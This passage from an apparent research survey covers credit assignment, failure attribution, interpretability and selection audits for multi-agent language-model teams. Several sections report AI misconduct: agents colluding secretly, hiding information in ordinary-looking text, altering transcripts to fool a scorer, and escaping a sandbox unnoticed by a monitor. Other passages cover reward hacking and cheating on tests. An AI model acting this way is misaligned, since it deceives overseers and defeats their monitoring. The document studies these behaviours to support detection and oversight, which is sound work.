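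The choice of method strongly affected how evenly agents shared the credit. On a planning test in the game Minecraft, the researchers scored evenness from 0, if one agent got all the credit, to 1, if all agents got equal shares. In teams with a central coordinator, removing agents gave a score of 0.58, because a few indispensable agents received most of the credit. Replacing the agents' models gave 0.93. A team's structure can therefore depend on an agent even when a cheaper model would do that agent's job almost as well.

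The same planning test also had language models predict how the team would do without a certain agent, which could be cheaper than running the reduced team. These predictions disagreed with actual runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model expected the reduced team to succeed when it failed. More capable models weren't consistently better at this.

### Mixing members across teams

A developer with many teams can also estimate each agent's contribution by regrouping the members. Twenty versions each of a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer can form 160,000 teams. But if each version adds a fixed amount to the team's score, there are only 77 unknowns: the overall average and 19 differences within each of the four roles. Scoring a hundred mixed teams, with each version in five of them, would be enough to roughly estimate the contributions of all 80 agents. The Capture the Flag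 ratings relied on the same idea.

If each agent's own result is also measured, the developer can separate an agent's direct effect on its own result from its indirect effect on its teammates' results, as animal breeders do. For example, support agents in teams of four might resolve an average of 10 complaints each. One agent resolves 14, but its three teammates resolve only 8 each. Its direct effect is +4 and its indirect effect is −2 on each teammate, so its total effect on the team is 4 + 3 × (−2) = −2. The developer has to assign teammates at random, or the agent may look harmful only because its teammates were weak.

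Regrouping fails as a way to assign credit when agents depend on particular partners. In the next example, coder A and tester X come from one team, and coder B and tester Y from another.

| | Tester X | Tester Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A** | 30 | 18 |
| **Coder B** | 18 | 26 |

Coder A is much better than coder B with tester X and much worse with tester Y. Judging by their averages, 24 for A and 22 for B, A would seem slightly better with any tester. A model that adds up individual effects predicts 25 for A with X, 21 for B with Y, and 23 for each of the two mixed pairs. Every prediction is off by 5, and more test runs wouldn't help because the error doesn't come from noise.

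The developer can detect this problem by leaving some teams out of the estimate and checking whether the model predicts their scores. Fixing it is harder, because with twenty versions in each of four roles, allowing for every pair adds 2,166 unknowns. Regrouping can also destroy what the developer wants to measure, for example if the agents carry notes about how to work with their old teammates.

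### Credit in training

Most recent work on credit in language-model teams is about training rather than selection. If every agent receives the team's reward, training encourages an agent that did nothing as much as the one that solved the problem. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver then gives the answer. The Thinker's credit was the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver got when it answered alone, so a Thinker that made no difference received zero.

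This method raised accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for the four models in the main comparison. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model's accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. The method also used more computation than the shared reward.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its method, SHARP, as based on the Shapley value, but the formula it uses for worker agents gives leave-one-out credit. SHARP masks one worker's part in a run and checks whether the final answer is still correct. SHARP averaged 32.6 on four research and question-answering tests, compared with 30.8 for the best earlier method, which gave all agents the same reward.

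Removing an agent measures what its presence is worth, not whether a particular message was good. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, calculate credit for single messages with a method called C3:

1. Return the run to the moment just before the message.
2. Have the same agent write several alternative messages.
3. Let the team finish the task several times from each alternative.
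4. Subtract the average result of the other alternatives from each message's own average.

If three messages lead to success in 75%, 50% and 25% of their continuations, the best one gets a credit of 37.5 points, which is 75 minus the average of the other two. With four continuations per message in a two-agent team, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on 16 continuations. The correlation was 0.29 for a model that had learned to predict the results.

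C3 works only if the record contains everything that affects how the run continues, including tool results and memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how easily a record can be incomplete. They restored saved states of a program that used no language model and whose tools failed at random 20% of the time. In 20 of 24 cases, the restored run differed from the original because the saved state didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. The restored copies all agreed with one another and the final results also matched, so comparing copies or checking only the final results wouldn't have revealed the fault.

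### When a shared reward encourages guessing

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, used the actual Shapley value to train agents that search a set of documents for contradictory pairs. The team combined its members' lists and received this score:

F1 = 2 × correct pairs / (reported pairs + real pairs)

Reporting another pair raises the expected F1 score if the pair's chance of being real is more than half the current F1. The untrained team of four had an F1 of 10.5%, so a pair with a 6% chance of being real was worth reporting. An agent rewarded for its own F1, which is usually lower than the team's, can gain by reporting pairs that are even less likely to be real.

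The Shapley value assigns the blame for each false report to the agent that made it. It also takes little compute here, because researchers can score any group by combining its members' lists, without having any agent repeat its work. The researchers added a rule that passes half of an agent's positive credit to the teammates whose messages it cited. The table shows the results for teams of four on new documents.

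| | Share of reported pairs that were real | Share of real pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 33.3% | 6.2% |
| **Reward for own result** | 12.2% | 5.5% |
| **Shared team reward** | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| **Shapley credit** | 58.4% | 9.2% |

With the shared reward, the team found more contradictions but also listed many false ones. Shapley credit improved both measures. For teams of eight, it also made the reports more accurate, but F1 rose only from 19.5% to 20.1%.

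These agents learned from their rewards, whereas a selection process only keeps or discards them. Selecting whole teams on F1 would favor guessing in the same way, but it wouldn't correct the agent responsible.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

When a task fails, a developer usually wants to know what went wrong in that run, not how much each agent contributes on average. Researchers call this problem *failure attribution*. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs. For each run, a method has to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest error whose correction would have let the team succeed.

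*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces suspicious steps forward to the failure. In one run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a correct table of films, but an assistant overlooked one entry when comparing it with another list, so the team answered five instead of six. DeFA correctly attributed the failure to the assistant's comparison rather than the final answer.

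The table shows the best results that these researchers and the creators of a third benchmark, TraceElephant, reported in 2026.

| | Failed runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who&When** | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| **Who&When Pro, sample of text runs** | 300 (89 for the agent score) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| **TraceElephant** | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

When simply given the whole Who&When record and asked for the cause, the same model identified the responsible agent in 62.5% of cases but the step in only 17.9%. Current methods can therefore often name the responsible agent, but they can't reliably find the exact mistake in a natural failure.

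*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, which records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Without the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy in identifying the responsible step fell from 30% to 17%, and accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%. Letting the method rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy by another three points.

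The definition can also change who is held responsible. In TraceElephant, if a coder makes an error that a tester is supposed to catch, the tester is responsible for missing it, because the team could still have recovered. Under Who&When's definition, the coder's earlier error would be decisive if correcting it would have saved the run. A developer who wants better code could reasonably prefer Who&When's definition, while one who wants better checking could prefer TraceElephant's.

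### Problems with the labels

Some labels in Who&When name an agent as the cause of a failure when the fault was in the surrounding software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the program running the agents crashed in 26 of the 58 runs of hand-built teams. In 25 runs the program supplied the final answer itself, but the labels name an agent as the cause.

*Who&When Pro* introduces errors deliberately instead of guessing what caused a failure. Its program replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the errors that turn the success into a failure, so the responsible step is known from the start.

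But the inserted errors can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based program to pick out the faulty step by examining each step in isolation. It succeeded in 95% to 100% of runs in two of the benchmark's agent systems. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped after the inserted error. Language models trained on labels for these errors found nearly every one, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Models without such training lost at most 9 points.

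DeFA uses models without this training, so the finding doesn't invalidate its score. But it matters for anyone who trains a diagnostic tool on inserted errors and then uses it on natural ones. On another benchmark, a similar word-based program found 65.7% of inserted errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones.

### From a diagnosis to the next version

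Several systems use credit or failure labels to decide what to change. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the Shapley value to a stock-trading team of seven agents: three analysts, three agents that summarize the market outlook, and a trader. The program periodically finds the agent with the lowest value. If that value is below a threshold, a language model studies that agent's successes and failures and adds the lessons to the agent's prompt.

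The team's structure makes the calculation practical. Of the 128 possible groups, 64 can't trade because they have no trader. The program skips groups that can't work and reuses the agents' earlier outputs, which cuts model calls by over 80%. The team outperformed versions with fixed prompts.

The agent with the least credit may not be the one most worth improving, because its role may be minor or another agent may duplicate its work. To find the agent most worth improving, Lu and colleagues gave one agent at a time an improved prompt and measured how much the team's result changed. This used 79% fewer tokens than computing Shapley values for the same prompt changes.

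Failure labels can also guide changes. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a program that turns records of past work into reusable skills, which raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points. In *HarnessForge* (2026), a supervising model traces each failure to planning, action or memory, then writes instructions for the next version.

Meta-Team and AGORA instead rely on the members' own reviews. In *Evolve as a Team*, the reviews cover whether any member was underused and whether some work went unchecked. Reviews take much less compute than experiments, but models were poor at predicting how a team would do without one of its members. So the developer still has to test whether the revised team does better.

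These systems use a diagnosis to redesign a team or an agent. A developer could combine this with team selection by using the diagnosis to propose edits and the team score to select which edited teams survive. A wrong diagnosis would then waste an attempt, but the resulting edit wouldn't necessarily spread.

### Credit for success and responsibility for harm

Failure attribution starts with a failed task, so it can miss a team that succeeds by doing something harmful. The developer has to measure the harm separately and repeat the credit calculation to find its source. Suppose the tester in the first example uploads customer data to an outside testing service, and the coordinator prevents some of these leaks. The table adds leaks per 100 jobs to the earlier scores.

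| Group | Score | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer alone** | 40 | 2 |
| **Writer and tester** | 70 | 14 |
| **Writer and coordinator** | 50 | 0 |
| **All three** | 90 | 10 |
| **Any group without the writer** | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values for the two measures are:

| | Credit for the score | Contribution to leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer** | 63.3 | 6.3 |
| **Tester** | 18.3 | 5.3 |
| **Coordinator** | 8.3 | −1.7 |

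The coordinator contributes least to the score but is the only member that reduces leaks. A developer who dropped the member with the least credit to save money would raise leaks from 10 to 14. The tester has more than twice the coordinator's credit for the score, yet removing it would stop all the leaks.

Lu and colleagues found a similar separation in a hand-designed medical team. Agents' contributions to accurate diagnoses often didn't match their contributions to ethical behavior, and some agents that improved accuracy made the team less ethical. Changing the counterproductive roles improved the team's ethics without reducing its accuracy.

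A large contribution to harm doesn't prove that an agent is at fault. The writer has the highest value for leaks only because the team has nothing to test without it. Replacing the writer with another one would tell a developer more than removing it, since the leaks would continue if the tester was the cause. The insider-trading teams would probably not have traded without the information agent, but passing on private signals was part of that agent's role. To judge responsibility, a developer also has to consider what information each agent had, what its instructions were and whether it could have prevented the harm.

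When members are redundant, leave-one-out credit can miss responsibility for harm, just as it can miss useful work. If two coders are both willing to cheat on a test, the team still cheats when either one is removed, so neither gets any blame. Harm can also come from how the work is divided, as with the login page that lost its security check. Correcting any one member might prevent such harm, even though each did its assigned job. The developer may then do better to change the scaffold, for example by letting the tester see the original request.

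## Interpreting a team of models

Credit calculations show which members a team's results depend on, and behavioral tests such as swapping a member show what changes those results. Neither shows how the team reaches its decisions. *Interpretability* researchers try to explain a model's behavior by examining what it computes. They developed most of their methods for single models, but a team does part of its work outside any model.

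### What researchers examine in one model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next piece of text. The activations depend on the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same. Researchers look for *features*, patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognizable, such as a user's occupation.

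One way to find a feature is to train a linear probe, as researchers did with the Capture the Flag agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training doesn't directly reward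 truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

Researchers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This text is informative because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

### Where a team's computation lies

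There are several more places to look in a team than in a single model. The last column of the table shows what happens when a developer selects among variants that differ only in their prompts and message routes.

| | What it contributes | How to examine it | How variants compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Each model's general abilities and tendencies | Study the activations they produce | Identical |
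| **Prompts** | Each agent's role, instructions and limits | Read them and test changes | Different |
| **Messages** | What agents tell each other | Read them and compare them with what each agent knew | Different as a result |
| **Shared files** | Notes, code and past results | Track who wrote and who read each entry | Different as a result |
| **Routing** | Who sees what, and in what order | Read the scaffold's code and trace real runs | Different |

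Suppose the tester in one version of the coding team receives the user's original request, while the tester in another version receives only the coder's summary. The first team detects when the coder removes a security check, and the second doesn't. Both teams run on the same model, so comparing their weights wouldn't explain the difference. AgentBreeder's starting scaffolds also shared one model but differed widely in safety.

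Examining the two testers separately wouldn't help either. They have the same prompt, and their activations will match if an evaluator gives them the same input. They differ in which inputs reach them. Comparing the two scaffolds would reveal the changed route in a line or two of code, but the developer would still have to work out its consequences.

### Information that no single message carries

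Even someone who reads every message can miss information if they consider the messages one at a time. Suppose two agents each send a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team acts only when the bits differ.

| Agent A's bit | Agent B's bit | Does the team act? |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | No |
| **0** | 1 | Yes |
| **1** | 0 | Yes |
| **1** | 1 | No |

*Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about the action, H, minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing a message:

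I(message; action) = H(action) − H(action, given the message)

The team acts half the time, so the uncertainty about whether it will act is one bit. If an observer sees that agent A sent a 1, the chance that the team will act is still 50%. Agent A's bit therefore carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about the action, and so does agent B's. Seeing both bits removes all the uncertainty, so together they carry 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

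Monitoring only one agent's messages could therefore provide no information about when this team will act. Checking pairs of agents isn't always enough either. If three agents send random bits and the team acts when the number of ones is odd, no pair of messages carries any information about the action. A team of ten has 1,013 possible groups of two or more members, and the work of checking every group grows quickly with team size.

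*Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two sources carry into four parts:

I(A, B; action) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

If the team copies A's bit, the information is unique to A. If both agents always send the same bit and the team follows it, the information is redundant, because either message alone is enough. In the example with differing bits, all the information is synergistic, because it exists only in the combination of the two bits.

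Real messages usually mix these parts. Suppose each agent independently sends a 1 90% of the time, and the team still acts when the bits differ. Each bit alone carries 0.21 bits of information about the action, and both together carry 0.68. The surplus, 0.68 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.26, equals the synergy minus the redundancy. A surplus of zero could therefore mean that a team has neither or has equal amounts of both. To separate them, researchers need a precise definition of redundancy, and there are several.

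### A guessing game without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied this decomposition to groups of ten agents that had to guess numbers adding up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. They didn't know one another's guesses or the size of the group. If all ten react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so a group needs members that react differently.

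Riedl compared three sets of instructions, testing each on 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The first set explained only the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

For each pair of agents, Riedl measured how much synergistic information their current guesses carried about their next guesses. Another test asked whether the group's total error predicted its next error better than the individual guesses did:

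I(current error; next error) − sum of I(one agent's guess; next error)

Short records tend to make such measures too high, so Riedl compared them with values from shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent made which guess. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time, which preserved each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others.

Under all three sets of instructions, the groups showed more synergy than the shuffled data. But the guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error only in groups whose agents had been told to think about the others. These groups also had the clearest lasting differences between members. Tests with three other large models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed to coordinate.

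The weights were the same in all three conditions, so the instructions alone changed how the groups coordinated, and there were no messages that a monitor could have read. Riedl wrote the instructions by hand, so this is evidence about unselected teams, but a search over prompts could make the same kind of change.

Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, so more coordination didn't clearly improve results. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need members that share a goal but contribute different things. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the study as an example of how to test whether a team is more than the sum of its parts.

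The method isn't yet suited to checking a particular team. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on the test of the group's error, fewer than expected by chance, although the combined result for all groups was highly significant. The study also used only one game, and its main measure of synergy covers only pairs. Synergy is also neither good nor bad in itself, since a coder and a tester who complement each other have it, and so do two agents that divide up the work of a fraud.

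### Probes on several agents at once

Activations may reveal coordination that agents leave out of their messages. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) looked for *secret collusion*, in which some agents cooperate toward an aim they hide from their overseers. They trained probes on committee discussions in which some members had secret instructions to collude. A probe scores each agent, and a rule combines these scores into a single score for the group.

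Combining the scores is difficult because the colluding agents haven't been identified. A committee of five has 26 possible groups of two or more. The monitor can search for the group that best fits the collusion pattern, or average the evidence over all possible groups. Rose and colleagues found that no rule worked best on every task.

They then applied the probes, without retraining, to a blackjack game in which agents used public messages to secretly signal which cards had been played. They measured detection by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For each of four open-weight models, the best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples from the committee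 discussions.

The probes transferred only partially to environments built by other researchers, where agents colluded without being told to. In one of these environments, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding runs, so uninstructed collusion can be hard to find in transcripts.

### Detecting an instruction or a decision

In the committee discussions, all the colluders and none of the honest agents had instructions to collude. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They also let some agents choose freely whether to collude, and trained others to collude without any instruction.

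| What the probe had to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|
| **Colluders and refusers, using the original probe** | 0.46 |
| **Colluders and refusers, using a probe trained on both** | 1.00 |
| **The same, after removing the instruction from the text** | 0.61 |
| **Agents that freely chose to join or refuse, after removing the instruction** | 0.73 |
| **Agents trained to collude and honest agents, with no instruction** | 0.995 |

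The original probe couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers at all. The retrained probe seemed to separate them perfectly, but it relied mostly on the instruction and on the note telling refusers to decline. The agents that chose freely had all received the same instruction, so the probe trained on their choices did detect something about the decision itself.

Mohsin and Rahman found two other problems with earlier evaluations. First, researchers scored discussions after the final vote. At that point, a simple rule based only on the votes reaches an AUROC of 0.990, but it detects nothing before the vote, when a monitor could still intervene. The second problem affects comparisons with text monitors. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's secret aim in public, so a monitor that reads only the public discussion had little evidence of collusion to detect.

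With a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of honest discussions, the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of collusion attempts, while the best monitor that Mohsin and Rahman could build from the agents' public positions caught 5%. Even so, a 1% false-alarm rate is high if collusion is rare. If one in every 1,000 discussions involved collusion, 100,000 discussions would produce 45 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The false-alarm rate can also change when a developer rewords the prompts, as happens in every round of a search over scaffolds.

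Neither study tested teams selected as whole groups. Selection can spread a harmful habit through a population without any instruction that mentions it, so a probe that detects instructions would miss the habit. The almost perfect result for agents trained to collude is encouraging, but their goal was in their weights. A search over prompts doesn't change the weights, so the result may not apply to teams selected that way.

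Probes may also find nothing if the harm comes from how the team divides its work. When the coding team lost its security check this way, no agent had to intend any harm, so their activations may show no sign of a harmful decision. Adding up the agents' scores wouldn't reveal that their jobs fit together badly.

### Are teams easier to read than single models?

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote a series of posts about collective AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that consists of many cooperating agents. One advantage of such a system is that developers could contain it by reducing the number of agents or limiting their communication, without retraining them. Observers can also monitor that communication, which is usually text when the agents are language models. Inside a model, by contrast, information passes between layers as numbers that people can't read directly.

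A complete log also shows what information each model had and when. In the Meta-Team example, the planner went back over the messages and found that the word counts were only estimates. A single model might have made the same mistake without leaving a record of where the counts came from.

However, messages can leave out important information. In the unselected consultancies, ethical constraints tended to disappear when a manager divided up the work, so a specialist's emails about financial projections could look ordinary. An observer might notice the missing constraints by comparing each subtask with the client's request, but not by checking the messages for anything suspicious. Agents can also hide information in normal-looking text, and Rose and colleagues cite evidence that rewording the messages doesn't always remove it.

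The investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shows both the value and the limits of written records. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but they couldn't run the main model, and the reports mention no analysis of activations. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they believed that a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained successful alterations. These were all small, but the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed better ones. However, OpenAI stated that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

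Selecting teams on results favors messages that help the team score, whether or not people can understand them. A rule that agents must label estimates, for example, helps both teammates and human readers. But EvoMAS subtracts points for every token a team uses, so a team whose agents communicate in a terse private shorthand could outrank one whose agents explain themselves. Such a code can become arbitrary, as the foraging robots' light signals did.

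A developer could test for this by giving an outside model the messages from early and late rounds and asking it to predict what the team will do next. If its predictions got worse while the team's score rose, the messages might have become harder to understand, or the team might be doing more of its work outside them.

### When models write down less of their reasoning

The case for reading a team's text also depends on how much each member writes down. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill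 and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives figures from these tests. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

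In another test, the institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

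These tests used single agents, but the results matter for teams. An agent that can solve a harder problem without writing anything down can send its teammates a conclusion with no visible reasoning behind it. Evolution can make this worse by concentrating the work in one member, as it did in AGORA's web-research team. Steps that might have appeared in messages between agents then happen inside one model.

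Examining activations could make up for some of this loss. Concern about unwritten reasoning is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to developing methods that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that translate activations into text already support some of the company's monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes that change, notes that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. In a team of such models, every member presents these difficulties, and overseers must also work out how to combine what they learn from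 each one.

In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues that no safeguard that relies on language can be completely sound, because models compute with numbers and translating these into words loses information. This applies to written reasoning and to probes for concepts that people define in words. Mickens therefore recommends adding safeguards that don't depend on understanding the model, such as *taint tracking*, in which software marks the data a model produces, follows it through the system, and blocks it from influencing parts the developer has declared off limits.

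The same idea could apply to the flow of information within a team. In the simulated investment firm, software could mark the confidential tip and everything an agent writes after reading it, then block any trade based on marked text. This would work even if the agents never mentioned the merger. But if the information agent passed its notes to everyone, everything the team wrote would soon be marked, and the software would block honest trades too. The firm would have to route public information separately, and a search that can change the message routes could undo that separation.

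## Auditing the selection process

An audit can examine the final team, the rule that scored it, and the history of selection that produced it. For the coding team whose tester skips slow tests, running the final team under time pressure could reveal the habit. The scoring rule would show why the habit helped the team's score, since the hidden tests missed most of the errors that the tester let through. The history would show which edit introduced the habit and which other teams inherited it.

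A developer who tests only the final team can find and repair a fault in that team. But the same scoring rule would favor the fault again in the next search, and related teams elsewhere may already have it.

### Records of the search

An auditor can test the final team at any time, but can examine how it was selected only if the developer kept records during the search.

| Record | Question it answers |
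|---|---|
| **Lineage of each variant** | Where did a habit come from, and which other teams may have it? |
| **Every change** | Which edit introduced the habit? |
| **All scores, with the number of tests behind each** | Did the variant win clearly or by luck? |
| **Rejected variants** | Did selection favor the riskier variants? |
| **Random seeds** | Would the search produce the same habit again? |
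| **Evaluator version** | Did the team improve, or did the test become easier? |

*RSIHub* (2026), a software framework for experiments with evolving agents, stores much of this automatically. It links each evaluated variant to its parent, score and cost, and to fingerprints of the evaluator and the tasks. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes.

Without a complete lineage, an auditor may be unable to trace a fault. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) considers agents that copy functions from one another's programs. The auditor has a test that reproduces the failure and knows which function is involved, but has no record of who copied what. The remaining evidence may fit several versions in the faulty program's ancestry, even though only one introduced the fault.

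AGORA, the system with different social structures, shows why a score should be reported with its sample size. In two web-research teams under competition, the file-handling agent became chair because it had succeeded on the only task that counted toward its score. Hwang and colleagues report that these teams scored 9 and 18 points lower than the same teams without a social structure.

Repeating a search with different seeds shows which results are due to chance. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) evolved a single agent's scaffold three times from the same starting point. The average scores on unseen tasks were all between 60.2 and 61.0, but only two of the five test sets improved in all three runs. Scores on the other three rose in some runs and fell in others.

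Saving the seeds doesn't guarantee that a run will repeat exactly. When Hwang and colleagues ran one experiment three times with the same seeds, 32 of 99 problems had different outcomes, probably because of small numerical differences. A complete log is more reliable. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that can return a run to the moment before a change, continue it with and without the change, and compare the results. The paper proposes this for self-improving agents but doesn't test it on any.

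### Whether selection favored risky variants

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey from September 2026, Gong and colleagues propose auditing at four levels: a single version of a system, one accepted change, a sequence of changes, and a family of descendants. The survey contains no audit experiment and no detection rates. Its contribution is a set of measurements, including one for the effect of selection on risk:

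shift in risk = Σ p(k) r(k) − Σ q(k) r(k)

Here r(k) is the risk of variant k, q(k) is its share of the proposed variants, and p(k) is its share after selection. Suppose the search proposes two variants equally often, one that takes harmful actions 10% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time. The average risk before selection is 20%. If the developer always keeps the riskier variant, selection raises the average risk by ten percentage points, to 30%. This increase is the covariance term of the Price equation divided by average fitness, with risk as the trait.

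An auditor who had only the surviving variant could measure its 30% but wouldn't know that the average proposal was safer. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows how to collect the missing data. The researchers evaluated every valid change to a single agent's program, including those the process didn't adopt. They used 56 tasks per setting that hadn't been used to write or choose the changes. They also reported separate results for tasks the old version had solved and tasks it had failed, since a higher average can hide new failures.

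If the evaluator changes during the search, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. Gong and colleagues recommend scoring the same saved versions of the team with both the old and the new evaluator. If an unchanged team scores as safer with the new one, the evaluator has become more lenient.

### How often AGORA's gate is wrong

AGORA's gate uses a statistical test to compare the revised team with the current one on 20 problems. The test calculates how likely a result at least as bad as the observed one would be if the revised team were as good as the current one. If the probability is 30% or less, the gate reverts the revision. Researchers often use a threshold of 5%, but Hwang and colleagues chose 30% because rerunning the same team changes about a third of the outcomes.

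Suppose the current team solves 10 problems. A team with a true success rate of 50% would solve 8 or fewer 25% of the time, and 9 or fewer 41% of the time. The gate therefore reverts a revision if the revised team solves 8 or fewer problems, but not if it solves 9. This means it rejects a harmless revision 25% of the time. If a revision lowers the true success rate to 40%, the team has a 40% chance of solving at least 9 problems and passing.

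These error rates are calculated from the rule, assuming the current team's 50% is exact, but its 10 successes are also partly luck. If reruns change a third of the outcomes, the gate rejects about 28% of harmless revisions.

AGORA also has a gate for individual agents' skills, which works the opposite way. If the current skill solves 10 problems, a new one must solve at least 12. The table compares the two rules.

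| True success rate after the change | Accepted unless clearly worse (at least 9 solved) | Accepted only if clearly better (at least 12 solved) |
|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 40% | 6% |
| **50%** | 75% | 25% |
| **60%** | 94% | 60% |

In this example, the stricter rule blocks most harmful changes but also rejects 40% of the real improvements. Testing on more problems would reduce both kinds of error. With 160 problems, a gate could reject only 5% of harmless revisions and still catch about 80% of drops from 50% to 40%.

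Small losses can also accumulate, because the gate compares each revision with the current team, not the original. A revision that drops from 50% to 45% passes 59% of the time, and the weaker team then becomes the baseline for the next revision. Also comparing each revision with the original team would make a slow decline easier to detect.

An auditor also has to check which changes bypass the gate. AGORA changes the chair after the gate has run, so the gate didn't test the leadership change behind the study's largest gain.

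### Testing for rare harms

Rare harms take many trials to detect. If a team causes harm with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a team causes no harm in 300 trials, its true rate could still be near 1%. In general, after n trials without harm, the highest rate still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is about 3/n.

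A team that causes harm in 1% of its jobs and handles 1,000 jobs a week would cause harm about ten times a week. To rule out that a team destroys a database once in 10,000 jobs, a developer would need about 30,000 clean trials. Twenty clean trials, the number used in AGORA's gate, are still consistent with a harm rate of about 14%.

The rule applies only to independent trials, and reworded versions of one task aren't independent. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) ran 405 attacks in each condition but didn't count them as 405 independent trials, because many were variants of the same tasks or repeats across lineages.

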